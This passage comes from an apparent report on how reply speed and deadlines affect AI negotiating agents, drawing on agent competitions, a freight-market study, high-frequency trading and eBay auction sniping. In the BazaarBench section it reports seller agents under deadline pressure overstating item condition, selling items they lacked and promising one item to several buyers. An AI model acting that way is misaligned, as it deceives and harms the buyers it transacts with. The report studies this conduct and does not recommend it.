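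Slow replies hurt the hard-headed agent most, because it makes nearly all its concessions in the last few minutes. Suppose the seller's agent will accept the first offer of $200 or more. If the student's agent makes an offer every six seconds, it buys the bicycle for $202. If it makes one every minute, its offer jumps from $193 to $219, so it pays $17 more.

The slow reasoning agent described earlier, which takes 251 seconds per reply, might not buy the bicycle. If it sets its price before it starts to reason, it must begin its last reply by 349 seconds for the message to arrive in time. At that point the formula allows an offer of only $167. The owner could avoid this by having ordinary code fill in the price just before the message goes out, since the formula takes almost no time to compute.

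### What a competition's clock rewards

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has compared bargaining programs every year since 2010. Each program negotiates with every other program in a range of scenarios. In the basic version, two programs take turns proposing deals that settle several issues at once, and neither knows the other's preferences. In the early editions, sessions lasted at most three minutes. The organisers' software can limit the number of rounds instead.

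If a negotiation limits the number of rounds, an agent can compute for as long as it likes between offers, but if it limits time, each agent's computing uses up time that both sides need. Two agents that each take a hundredth of a second per offer can exchange 9,000 pairs of offers in three minutes. If one of them takes two seconds, they can exchange only about 90. The faster agent gets no more offers than the slower one in that session, because they take turns. Fast code still helps over a whole tournament, because a slow agent exchanges few offers with every opponent, while a fast agent does so only with slow opponents.

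Some ANAC scenarios also penalise late agreements by multiplying the deal's value by d^t, where d is a discount factor and t is the share of the session that has passed. Suppose d is 0.5 and two agents need thirty exchanges to agree. They keep 99% of the deal's value if each exchange takes a tenth of a second, but only 56% if each takes five seconds.

Many successful entrants spent their computing time on predicting how far the opponent would concede. De Jonge doubted that this was necessary and tested a much simpler strategy, MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers). Before the talks begin, the agent ranks every possible deal from best to worst for its owner. On each turn, if the opponent has made at least as many different offers as the agent has, the agent proposes the next deal on its list. Otherwise it repeats one of its old offers at random. It accepts any offer that is within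 its owner's limit and at least as good as the worst deal it would currently propose.

The negotiation strategy MiCRO does not estimate what the opponent wants or track time, yet it outperformed the strongest entrants from the 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 competitions. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, report that it then came ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition and second of 15 in 2023. They add that a later analysis rated it the best entrant of 2022 by a different test, based on whether agents that all use a strategy would have reason to switch to another.

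de Jonge concluded that the competition's scenarios were too simple, not that predicting an opponent is useless. Nor does MiCRO's success prove that speed wins negotiations, because the comparison did not separate its speed from the quality of its offers. It does show that extra computing between offers bought very little in these scenarios.

MiCRO still needs its opponent to reply quickly. Suppose the student's agent and the seller's agent both use it, start at $160 and $260, and move a dollar at a time. They meet at around $210 after about 100 offers. At a hundredth of a second per offer, that takes about one second. If a language model took four seconds to make each offer, a three-minute session would end with the two sides more than $50 apart.

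With more than two parties, the slowest one can hold up the rest. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues designed a version of MiCRO that makes a new offer only when every other party has made or accepted at least as many different offers as it has. The rule stops two flexible agents from conceding to each other while a third concedes nothing. This version beat the competition's winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. But with a time limit, a party that computes slowly would delay everyone's concessions, even if it was willing to concede.

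More computing may be worthwhile when there are too many possible deals to rank. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) tested an agent that simulates how the talks might continue (Monte Carlo tree search) in a scenario with ten billion possible deals. The experiment was meant to represent an agent that doesn't know how much time it has, so the deadline was set so far off that no session reached it. The results don't show whether the search would be worthwhile in a three-minute negotiation.

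### A freight market with a 90-second limit

Language models take far longer over an offer than these programs do, so a time limit can exclude some models. This happened in a simulated freight market that de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) built for *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*. They work for Freight Technologies, which develops negotiation software for freight. Each shipper's agent negotiated with every carrier's agent at the same time, with at most 12 turns per pair. A matching procedure then gave each shipper at most one carrier, based on the agreed prices, so an agent could agree a price and still lose the job to a rival.

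The main tournament compared nine negotiating engines, which ranged from fixed rules to machine learning. None of them was best in every market. The simplest engine accepted offers above a threshold that fell as its turns ran out:

threshold = floor + (target − floor) × (1 − share of turns used)²

de Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe this threshold as falling slowly at first, but squaring makes it fall fastest at the start. The engine gives up 44% of the range in the first quarter of its turns and 75% by halfway. As a carrier in the balanced market, it won work in 93% of negotiations, more than any other engine, but lost an average of $45.80 per negotiation against the route's reference price. An engine that had learned by imitating a stronger one won work only 79% of the time but gained $98.50. That is the trade-off that Faratin and colleagues' formula would predict for an agent that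 concedes early.

Agents also lost deals for reasons unrelated to time. One engine was trained only on isolated negotiations, with no rivals. Its match rate fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them.

de Avila-Armenta and colleagues then put nine language models into smaller markets, for 40 simulated days in each role. A model had 90 seconds to answer each call and could try three times before it forfeited. The results for models acting as shippers were:

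| Model | Average time per call | Days with a match | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2:1b | 2.3 s | 50% | $3 |
| qwen2.5:1.5b | 2.3 s | 97% | $463 |
| qwen2.5:7b | 2.4 s | 60% | $407 |
| llama3.1:8b | 2.5 s | 100% | $549 |
| deepseek-r1:7b | 10.6 s | 100% | $585 |
| deepseek-r1:1.5b | 21.7 s | 95% | $380 |
| llama3.3:70b | 30.2 s | 97% | $1,264 |
| qwen2.5:72b | 31.0 s | 100% | $909 |
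| deepseek-r1:70b | 92.0 s | 2.5% | $4 |

The nine models averaged about 22 seconds. llama3.3:70b was slower but earned the highest average profit of any shipper, including the three engines in the same markets, which earned $1,118 to $1,163. Its lead over the engines was not statistically significant. The language models lost significantly to the two strongest engines in 32 of 36 comparisons across both roles and won none.

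deepseek-r1:70b almost always ran out of time and found a match on only one day in forty. In the logs of three failed negotiations, eight of its nine attempts ended at about 92 seconds and the other failed early because of a server error. So a reply that took 30 seconds cost a model nothing, while one that took slightly more than 90 cost it nearly every deal. The rules gave no bonus for answering early, so a model only had to be fast enough.

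The failure may be due more to the computer than to the model. All the experiments ran on one workstation whose graphics card had 24 gigabytes of memory. None of the three largest models fit, so part of each ran from ordinary memory, which is slower. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues caution that better hardware or a longer limit could change the result. They also asked the DeepSeek models to skip their reasoning when acting as shippers, but this did not reliably make them faster.

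Invalid replies waste time too, because the model has to try again. llama3.2:1b took only 2.3 seconds per call, but as a shipper it gave a usable answer on its first attempt just 26% of the time. The time a model takes to give a valid reply is thus a better basis for comparison than the time it takes to give any reply.

Some outcomes were worse than missing a deal. As a carrier, deepseek-r1:70b also matched on only one day in forty, yet it did significantly better than the simplest engine. That engine lost $60.90 a day on average, while a model that forfeited scored zero.

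### Leaving time for a person

A designer who knows the time limit can choose a model that fits it. In the bargaining games of *Choose Your Agent*, players had 60 seconds for each proposal. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed slightly better in simulations than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it took more than 40 seconds to reply. The experimenters chose Flash, which averaged 10.55 seconds per reply.

The slower model, Pro, would have finished within the turn if it had acted alone. But in two versions of the game, the AI advised a person, who would have had less than 20 seconds to read Pro's advice and decide. The paper suggests that even Flash's delay led some people to ignore the AI and make their own moves, although the experiment did not test this by varying the delay. An agent that must consult its user before every offer may therefore need a faster model than one that can act alone.

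### When a quick, weaker answer wins

Under a time limit, all replies that arrive before the deadline count equally. In other settings, each extra second makes the result worse, and a weaker but faster model can do better than a stronger one. The clearest measurements come from share trading, a fighting game and streams of events rather than bargaining, so they are more useful for understanding the trade-off between speed and quality than for estimating how much a shopping agent would lose.

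In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made models faster by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which also makes the models less accurate. They tested models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters in a trading simulation based on one day's prices for two stocks. Every agent saw the same information, and those that replied sooner got better prices.

| Model | Time per reply | Return for the day |
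|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 14 billion, 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion, a fifth of layers at 4 bits | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 14 billion, two-fifths of layers at 4 bits | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 14 billion, three-fifths of layers at 4 bits | 558 ms | 0% |
| 7 billion, 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |

A modest speed-up raised the larger model's return, but a greater speed-up worsened its decisions enough to erase the gain. The smaller model lost money at both speeds, and lost more at the faster one. Because the simulation was designed to reward speed, these returns show how speed traded off against decision quality under its rules, not what traders could earn.

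Speed helped more in the fighting game, *Street Fighter*, but the quality of decisions still mattered. Compressing a model with 3 billion parameters cut its reply time to 200 milliseconds, and it won 80% of its matches against an uncompressed copy of itself. A model half that size replied in 142 milliseconds and did worse. The game can process only about five actions a second, so replying in less than 200 milliseconds brings no benefit. Similarly, if a seller's agent checks its messages once a minute, the buyer's agent may gain nothing by answering in one second instead of six.

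In *StreamDecisionBench*, Lin and Wang (2026) studied software that keeps applying a model's last answer until a new one arrives. In one scenario, a call centre must pause its recording while a customer reads out card details. If the correct answer arrives late, the software keeps applying a wrong one until then. They therefore measured the share of time the software was applying the right answer, averaged over streams that updated at intervals from half a second to eight seconds.

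| Model | Typical reply time | Correct answers, ignoring time | Share of time right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 1.36 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 1.31 s | 43.5% | 30.9% |

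Jev got more than a third of its answers wrong and still beat Astra, which got almost none wrong. Turning off reasoning helped Terra, which stayed fairly accurate, but not Luna, which lost half its accuracy.

The ranking depends on how long an answer stays right. As an approximation,

share of time right = accuracy × (1 − latency ÷ time for which an answer stays right)

For Jev and Astra, the break-even point is about 5.9 seconds. Jev does better if the right answer usually changes sooner than that, and Astra does better if it lasts longer. Lin and Wang's results fit this pattern. When updates came every eight seconds, Astra was right 87.5% of the time, the highest share of the six, compared with 61.6% for Jev.

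In ordinary haggling, the right answer usually lasts much longer, because little changes until the agent replies. The main danger is that the offer disappears first. Suppose the slow agent, at 251 seconds per reply, would win its user $30, and the fast one, at 6 seconds, would win $20. If an offer could vanish at any moment and lasts D seconds on average, it survives a delay of L seconds with probability exp(−L/D). The slow agent is the better choice if

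30 × exp(−251/D) > 20 × exp(−6/D), which gives D > 604 seconds

So if the deal takes one reply, the user should choose the slower agent when offers last longer than about ten minutes on average. If it takes three replies, offers need to last about half an hour. The slower agent would therefore be the better choice for the many second-hand listings that stay up for days, but not for a concert ticket that three other people are trying to buy.

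An agent might also combine two models. Lin and Wang recalculated their results as if a fast model answered first and a slower one corrected it. The best pair was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for its fast model alone. A bargaining agent could use the fast model to ask questions or keep a conversation going, but not safely to accept a price, because the slower model can't correct a binding acceptance.

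### More deals under pressure, and more broken promises

A deadline can also harm users when every agent has plenty of computing time. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated three second-hand markets with 100 agents each. After 30 simulated days, they copied each market and let the model being tested control 20 of the agents for another week. In some copies, these agents kept their ordinary instructions. In others, they also had to make at least three sales within five simulated days and two purchases within three.

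Across five models, the agents under pressure committed to 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 under ordinary instructions. The share of the tested agents' completed purchases linked to a seller's failure also rose, from 14% to 19%. In these cases, the seller had overstated an item's condition, sold something it did not have, or promised one item to several buyers. Of the 170 affected purchases under pressure, 161 involved an item the seller had also promised to someone else.

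Accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so a seller's agent negotiating with two buyers could accept both offers, each of which looked reasonable in its own conversation. All five models made more attempts to do this under pressure, and the total rose from 71 to 107. Some of that increase reflects the larger number of deals, but attempts per 100 deals also rose, from 4.9 to 5.6.

Under this pressure, the share of purchases linked to sellers' failures rose by about ten percentage points in two of the markets, but not in the one whose other agents ran on GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues added the sales targets, the deadlines and a limit on purchase prices together, so their results can't show how much the deadlines alone contributed. The extra deals did not often give users what they had asked for. Only 12% of the agents under pressure met both targets, compared with 7% of agents that were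 never given the targets.

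## What did high-frequency trading show about races for speed?

A shopping agent usually needs only to reply before an offer lapses, but a trading firm on a stock exchange often has to reply before its rivals do. A few millionths of a second can decide which firm makes the money. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, have raced like this for about two decades. Their records are the best evidence of what happens when a market rewards the fastest trader.

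### How a quote goes out of date

Most exchanges run a continuous order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Traders can add an offer (a quote), cancel one or trade against one at any moment. The exchange processes their messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so a trader who cancels a quote is still bound by it until the exchange processes the cancellation. When several quotes have the same price, the earliest trades first, a rule called time priority.

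Suppose a share is worth $100. A trading firm, Q, offers to sell 100 shares at $100.01 and to buy 100 at $99.99, hoping to earn a cent a share from investors who want to trade at once. Then a related price jumps in Chicago, and every firm can see that the share is now worth $100.10. Q sends a message cancelling its offer to sell, while five other firms send orders to buy at $100.01. Q loses nothing if its message arrives first. Otherwise, the firm whose order arrives first gains 9 cents a share, or $9, at Q's expense, which traders call sniping.

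All six firms in this race have the same information. Even if they react at the same instant with the same equipment, the exchange has to process one message first, and its sender wins. If the firms are equally fast, Q saves its quote one time in six.

### Why firms spend the prize on the race

Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, worked out how such races affect the price of trading. To continue the example, suppose that investors trade with Q 90 times an hour, 100 shares at a time, and that public news moves the share's value by 10 cents ten times an hour. Q sells at h cents above the share's value and buys at h cents below it, so h is half the spread between the two prices.

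With N equally fast firms, Q keeps what investors pay but loses the race (N − 1)/N of the time. Each of the other firms wins 1/N of the total prize from sniping. Firms will switch between quoting and sniping until both pay equally well, which happens when investors' payments equal the whole prize:

90 × h = 10 × (10 − h), which gives h = 1 cent

At that spread, investors pay $90 an hour, and the sniping prize is also $90 an hour. Each fast firm earns an equal share of the $90, whether it quotes or snipes. If the equipment needed to compete costs $15 an hour, firms keep joining the race until nobody gains from it:

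| Fast firms | Each firm earns per hour | Each firm's profit after equipment | Total spent on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $75 | $15 |
| 2 | $45 | $30 | $30 |
| 3 | $30 | $15 | $45 |
| 6 | $15 | $0 | $90 |

With six firms, everything that investors pay is spent on equipment. If an even faster link becomes available, the first firm to buy it wins every race until the others catch up. Each firm then returns to its old share but spends more on equipment. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of trading rules, Aldridge (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms would all do better if none invested, but each does better by investing.

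Cheaper equipment doesn't end the waste. If it cost $9 an hour instead of $15, ten firms would race and still spend $90 in total. Faster equipment doesn't narrow the spread either. The equation for h has no term for speed, so investors pay the same cent a share whether the firms react in a second or a microsecond.

The race also makes large trades more expensive. If Q offers 200 shares instead of 100, a sniper takes all 200 whenever the quote goes out of date, but most investors still want only 100. Q therefore has to charge more for the second hundred.

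If nobody could snipe, the spread in this example would vanish, but real spreads would remain because they also cover the quoting firm's losses to traders with private information.

### Shorter openings, same profit

To see whether real markets behave like this, Cramton and colleagues studied two products that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Over minutes or hours, the correlation between their price changes is close to 1. But in 2011, it was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond. For a moment after one price moves, the other is out of date and someone can snipe it.

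Such openings appeared about 800 times a day. The median one lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Competition normally shrinks profits, because a shop that earns $5 on an item can be undercut by one willing to earn $4. A sniper can only compete by arriving sooner, so competition shortened the openings without making them less profitable. The number of openings rose and fell with how much the market was moving, which also fits the model.

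Cramton and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year. But they already knew how to look for it, so the figure was little help in estimating the cost of sniping across a whole market.

### Counting the losers

Ordinary market records can't show a race because they leave out failed messages, such as an order to buy shares that someone else had already bought. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained these messages through the UK's financial regulator. Their data cover all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015.

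An event counted as a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the UK's hundred largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If the messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come so close together. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. The races in one share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and 22% of the day's trading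 by value took place in them.

The average race was worth only about £2. In about a fifth of races, the winner would have had a loss at the price one second later, so the signals that set off races were less reliable than in the model.

Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, as one would expect if a few rivals are about equally fast and everyone else is too slow to compete. The owners of outdated quotes, however, were less likely than Q to try to cancel them. The six leading firms tried to cancel in 35% of the races that threatened their quotes, and other firms in fewer than 8%. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time a slower firm realises its quote is out of date, it has already heard that someone has traded on it.

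They showed that the model can accommodate such firms without changing the spread. In the example, a slow firm that quotes at the same prices as Q would collect $90 an hour from investors, lose all of it to snipers, and break even. In London, firms outside the leading six supplied 58% of the shares traded in races and took only about 20%, so most of the losses fell on slower firms. The leaders' own quotes did nearly as badly when a race caught them, losing 1.70 basis points on average compared with 1.93 for everyone else. (A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent.)

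### What the races cost

Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or £42 on every £1 million of shares. On £10,000 of shares bought for a pension, that is 42 pence, which the buyer would hardly notice. The cost is easier to see as a share of the spread, which is what traders pay to trade immediately. Outside the races, the spread was about 3.2 basis points, and 0.53 basis points of that covered sniping losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading immediately by 17%. They calculated this saving from a model and did not observe it in a market that had ended its races.

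The estimate depends heavily on how close together two messages must arrive to count as a race:

| Longest gap allowed | Share of trading in races | Estimated saving if races ended |
|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% |
| Main estimate (usually about 200) | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 28% |
| 3,000 microseconds | 44% | 42% |

A short window misses firms that were racing with slower equipment, while a long one may include firms that were responding to the first trade rather than to the news that caused it. The main estimate is a sensible compromise, but the true saving could easily be half or twice as large.

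The races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK. Scaling that up to stock markets worldwide gives around $5 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure assumes that other exchanges work like London's did in the autumn of 2015. US shares trade on many more venues, which creates more opportunities for quotes to differ between venues. The estimate also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies.

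The $5 billion is also the prize that firms competed for, not the amount they spent to win it. In the model they spend all of it, because any firm can buy the equipment and compete. In London six firms won most of the races, so some of the money was probably profit. Investors paid the full amount either way, but only the part spent on cables, microwave links and special hardware was wasted.

### Did investors gain from fast trading?

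Most investors still pay less to trade than they did when people set prices. The studies in Aldridge's survey found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. High-frequency firms also tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, which makes prices more accurate.

Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading lowered trading costs overall, but most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Replacing a person at a screen with a program makes it much cheaper to keep quotes up to date, while cutting the program's reaction time from ten microseconds to five mostly changes which firm wins. The early gains are therefore weak evidence that the later race was worth its cost.

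Taiwan's stock exchange provides more direct evidence for continuous trading. Until 2020 it matched orders in frequent batches, then it began matching them as they arrived. According to a study Aldridge describes, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while large companies' share prices became only marginally more accurate. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. A market can work better on average after it starts to reward speed, while some of its users do worse.

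### The forecast of high-frequency negotiation

AI agents may be heading the same way, according to *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025). They think users may well want their agents to bargain at ever higher frequency to get the best deals. They call this high-frequency negotiation and suggest it could matter as much to future societies as high-frequency trading does now.

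They see a benefit as well as a danger. In one of their examples, two people's agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One agent gives way in exchange for virtual currency, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more. People would rarely bother to haggle over such things, but agents could do it all day, and the extra computing would go into working out who wants what most. The danger is that agents with better models, data and tools would win slightly better terms each time, and the gap between users would grow with the number of deals.

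That argument is about how often agents negotiate, not how quickly they reply. Tomašev and colleagues support it with Zhu and colleagues' finding that stronger agents get better prices, but the agents in that experiment took turns, so replying faster gave no advantage. In the holiday example, an agent that arrives late can still pay the other to step aside, and arriving a millisecond earlier is worth very little.

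The comparison with trading is stronger on how small sums add up. Races worth £2 each came to £60 million a year in the UK, and small losses on each purchase could add up for users with weaker agents. Users could also face the same prisoner's dilemma over agent quality. Each user gains by upgrading, but when both sides upgrade, the gains nearly cancel out, as in Project Deal.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn of crashes. They report that automated trading is thought to have triggered the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices suddenly collapsed. Aldridge, citing one of the same studies, concludes that high-frequency firms did not start the crash but made it worse as other traders' offers disappeared. Negotiating agents could cause something similar only if many of them reacted to each other's prices at once. Thousands of sellers' agents that reprice from the same data might do so,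 as the two booksellers' programs did with a single book.

### Where agents would race, and where they wouldn't

Agents could snipe each other if their principals posted public, binding offers that went to the first taker. Suppose a hotel's agent lists a room on these terms, and then a storm grounds every flight from the nearby airport, making the room worth $100 more. The hotel's agent tries to raise the price while agents for stranded travellers and resellers try to book the room at the old price.

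If the hotel always loses that race, and it happens to one room in twenty, the hotel has to charge every guest a little extra to cover the loss. The extra charge, m, follows from the same reasoning as the spread:

0.95 × m = 0.05 × (100 − m), which gives m = $5

Ordinary guests would pay $5 more a night because of a race they weren't part of. The hotel could avoid this by confirming each booking before it becomes binding, but then travellers could no longer rely on the listed price.

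Language models would probably be too slow to run such a race themselves. The fast agent described earlier takes six seconds to reply, about 800,000 times the usual winning margin in London. An owner who wanted to win would have the model decide in advance what to buy and at what price, then have ordinary code make the purchases.

Haggling over a used bicycle differs from high-frequency trading in almost every respect. The student sends his $230 offer to the seller alone, so no third party can see or accept it. No news report makes every used bicycle worth $10 more at once, and the sale of one is a poor guide to the value of another in worse condition. If the seller learns that hers is worth more, she can decline the offer. Answering a complicated offer also takes more judgement than sniping, which takes hardly any.

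Private haggling has more in common with bond trading. Aldridge points out that most corporate bonds, and many currencies and other assets, trade directly between a customer and a dealer rather than on an exchange. Prices depend on how many dealers the customer can reach and what the customer knows. Dealers in US municipal bonds charge much smaller markups on larger trades, so the smallest investors pay the highest markups. When a US reporting system began publishing the prices of completed corporate bond trades, customers' costs fell. A record of what others paid may therefore help a shopper's agent more than a faster reply would.

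Bond traders' experience also suggests that asking many sellers at once has limited benefits. A customer can request quotes from several dealers, and the best quote wins, but customers for one common type of credit swap usually contact only a few. A dealer competing against many rivals has reason to fear that if it wins, it has misjudged the price, so it quotes more cautiously. In markets where sellers approach dealers one after another, a dealer who guesses that others have already refused will offer a worse price. An agent that contacts twenty sellers could run into similar problems if the sellers can tell.

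A request for quotes rewards speed only if the buyer takes the first response, as the buyers' agents in Microsoft's market mostly did. If buyers do this regardless of price, and the first seller to reply earns $100 in profit from a job, sellers could together spend up to $100 on replying faster, and none would have a reason to lower their price.

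## What did online auctions and ticket sales show about bidding software?

Whether bidding software tries to act first or last depends on the rules of the sale. Trading firms race to be first because an exchange processes orders as they arrive. Ticket bots also race to be first, buying seats the moment a sale opens. On eBay, people have long used software to bid in the final seconds, when nobody has time to respond. This is also called sniping, but unlike sniping in trading, it doesn't involve outdated quotes.

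### Why not let the proxy do it?

eBay asks each bidder for a maximum and then bids on their behalf, which it calls proxy bidding. The price stands one small increment above the second-highest maximum. Suppose the seller auctions her bicycle with an opening price of $200 and increments of $5. If the student enters $260 and a rival enters $230, the student leads at $235 and pays that if nobody else bids.

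The bidder wins if his maximum is higher than his rival's, and the rival's maximum sets the price he pays. He seems to gain nothing by entering less than his true maximum of $260 or by entering it later, and eBay used to advise bidders to enter their true maximum early. But many bidders ignored this advice, and Roth and Ockenfels explained in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* why they could be right to.

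Some people bid slightly more than the current price and bid again whenever someone overtakes them, which is not how eBay intends the proxy to be used. Suppose the rival has entered only $205 but would go up to $250. If the student enters $260 on the first day, the rival keeps bidding until she reaches $250, and he pays $255. If he enters $260 five seconds before the end, she has no time to respond and he pays $210. He would pay $210 even if she were willing to go to $280, in which case an early bid of $260 would have lost.

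Experts have another reason to bid late. When a known dealer bids on an antique, other bidders learn that it is probably genuine. One collector complained to Roth and Ockenfels that an expert who bids early gives everyone else a free authentication.

The third reason depends on late bids sometimes failing to arrive. Suppose the student and a rival would both pay $260, and a last-second bid gets through 80% of the time. If they bid early, they push the price up to $260 and neither gains anything. If both wait, there is a 16% chance that only the student's bid arrives, and he then gets the bicycle for $200. Waiting is worth $9.60 on average to each of them. They don't need to agree to wait, since each knows that an early bid would start a bidding war. The seller loses $21.60 on average, even if an unsold bicycle is still worth $200 to her.

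This tacit truce doesn't benefit the bidders if late bids always arrive, because the price then reaches $260 anyway. But sniping against an incremental bidder works better when late bids arrive reliably.

### eBay against Amazon

All three reasons assume that the auction ends at a fixed time. Amazon ran similar auctions around 2000, but if someone bid in the last ten minutes, it kept the auction open until ten minutes had passed without a new bid. A sniper there gained nothing by waiting, because other bidders still had time to respond.

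Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions on each site, half for computers and half for antiques, from October 1999 to January 2000. For Amazon, they counted back from when the auction would have ended without the late bid.

| Auctions whose last bid came in | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The last five minutes, computers | 40% | about 3% |
| The last five minutes, antiques | 59% | about 3% |
| The last minute, both | 37% | 0.4% |
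| The last ten seconds, both | 12% | 0% |

Experienced bidders bid later than novices on eBay, but if anything earlier on Amazon. Procrastination alone would not explain this difference. A larger share of bids on antiques came late, which fits the idea that experts bid late to hide what they knew.

Bidding late didn't guarantee a win. In 23 of the 89 eBay auctions with a bid in the last minute, an earlier proxy bid still won. Late bidders also risked missing the end. In a survey of people who had bid in the last minute, 86% said that at least one auction had closed before their bid arrived.

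### Changing only the closing rule

eBay had more bidders and more goods than Amazon, and people chose which site to use, so the comparison could not prove that the closing rule caused the difference. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, removed these other differences in a laboratory. Two people at a time bid for an imaginary item, which each could redeem for a private sum between $6 and $10. In an early stage, either could always answer the other's bid. In a late stage, each could make one last bid.

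| Closing rule | People bidding late by the 18th auction | Early price as a share of the final price |
|---|---|---|
| A late bid reopens the auction; 80% of late bids arrive | about 10% | over 90% |
| Fixed close; 80% of late bids arrive | about 50% | about 70% |
| Fixed close; all late bids arrive | about 80% | under 50% |

About 40% of people bid late at first under every auction rule, but the rates diverged as bidders gained experience. Late bidding, or sniping, became most common when late bids never failed, which is the opposite of what the tacit truce explanation predicts. Ariely and colleagues concluded that much of the sniping was a response to incremental bidders, who raise their bids step by step. Software that places late bids reliably should therefore make sniping more attractive, as long as some other bidders still bid incrementally.

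The last column matters to any agent that tries to learn from the current price. In auctions with a fixed close and reliable late bids, the price before the final stage was less than half what the winner paid.

Reopening the auction produced slightly higher revenue, and the person who valued the item more won slightly more often. Under a fixed close, lost bids did more harm than late bidding. Among experienced bidders, the higher-value bidder won 98% of the time when every late bid arrived and 88% when one in five failed. Median revenue was $6.73 when every late bid arrived and $6.62 when some failed. With only two bidders, a single lost bid can decide an auction, so Ariely and colleagues expected a smaller effect in auctions with more bidders or more reliable connections.

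### What a sniper gains

The gain from last-second bidding was small in real auctions. Ely and Hossain (2006), in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, entered 566 eBay auctions for new DVDs in 2004. They chose a maximum bid for each film in advance. In 294 auctions they submitted it on the first day, and in the other 272 a sniping service submitted it in the last five seconds.

After adjusting for differences between the auctions, sniping gained the bidders about 18 cents per auction, a little over 1% of their average maximum of $14.05. That is a noticeable improvement on their average gain of $1.32 per auction, but a bidder would have to buy many DVDs for it to justify much effort. Sniping also raised their chance of winning by about nine percentage points and cost the sellers 30 to 40 cents per auction.

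Ely and Hossain found that sniping gained little, even though incremental bidders are easy to exploit, because bidding early also reduced competition. An early bid provoked the people already bidding, but it sent newcomers to other auctions of the same film. The researchers faced an average of 2.5 opponents when they bid early and 3.9 when they sniped. Newcomers who want a one-off antique have no other auction to join, so sniping may gain more there, although the experiment can't show that.

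Only two of the 272 late bids failed to get through, so by 2004 a truce that depended on late bids getting lost could hardly explain sniping by software.

Other field evidence points the same way but doesn't settle the size of the effect. In *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment by Gray and Reiley in which sniping lowered final prices by 2.54%, though the difference could have been due to chance. They also cite Glover and Raviv's finding that Yahoo auctions with extensions sold for substantially more than those with a fixed close. Yahoo let sellers choose the rule, so some of the gap may come from differences between the sellers who chose each one.

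### The bidders who don't come back

Sniping may harm the marketplace more than it harms the seller. Backus and colleagues, who all had ties to eBay, studied first-time bidders who were leading with one minute to go and then lost. About 51% of those who lost the lead in the last three seconds did not bid in another eBay auction within a year, compared with about 48% of those who lost it a little earlier.

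That simple comparison could mislead, because snipers do best in auctions with few bidders, and those auctions may attract people who are more likely to return anyway. Backus and colleagues therefore used time zones to compare newcomers. At midnight in California, most of the East Coast is asleep, and a bidder has almost a 15% chance of losing to a sniper. At midnight in New York, when Californians are still bidding, the chance is about 8%. This comparison gave a much larger effect, about 18 percentage points in the strictest version.

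The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Simple estimates ranged from about 1 to 5 points, and those based on time zones ranged from 15 to 38. The time-zone method also assumes that Californians and New Yorkers would otherwise be equally likely to return. When Backus and colleagues counted anyone outbid in the last six seconds as a victim of sniping, the simple estimate fell almost to zero. They think this suggests that people mind being outbid only when they had no time at all to respond.

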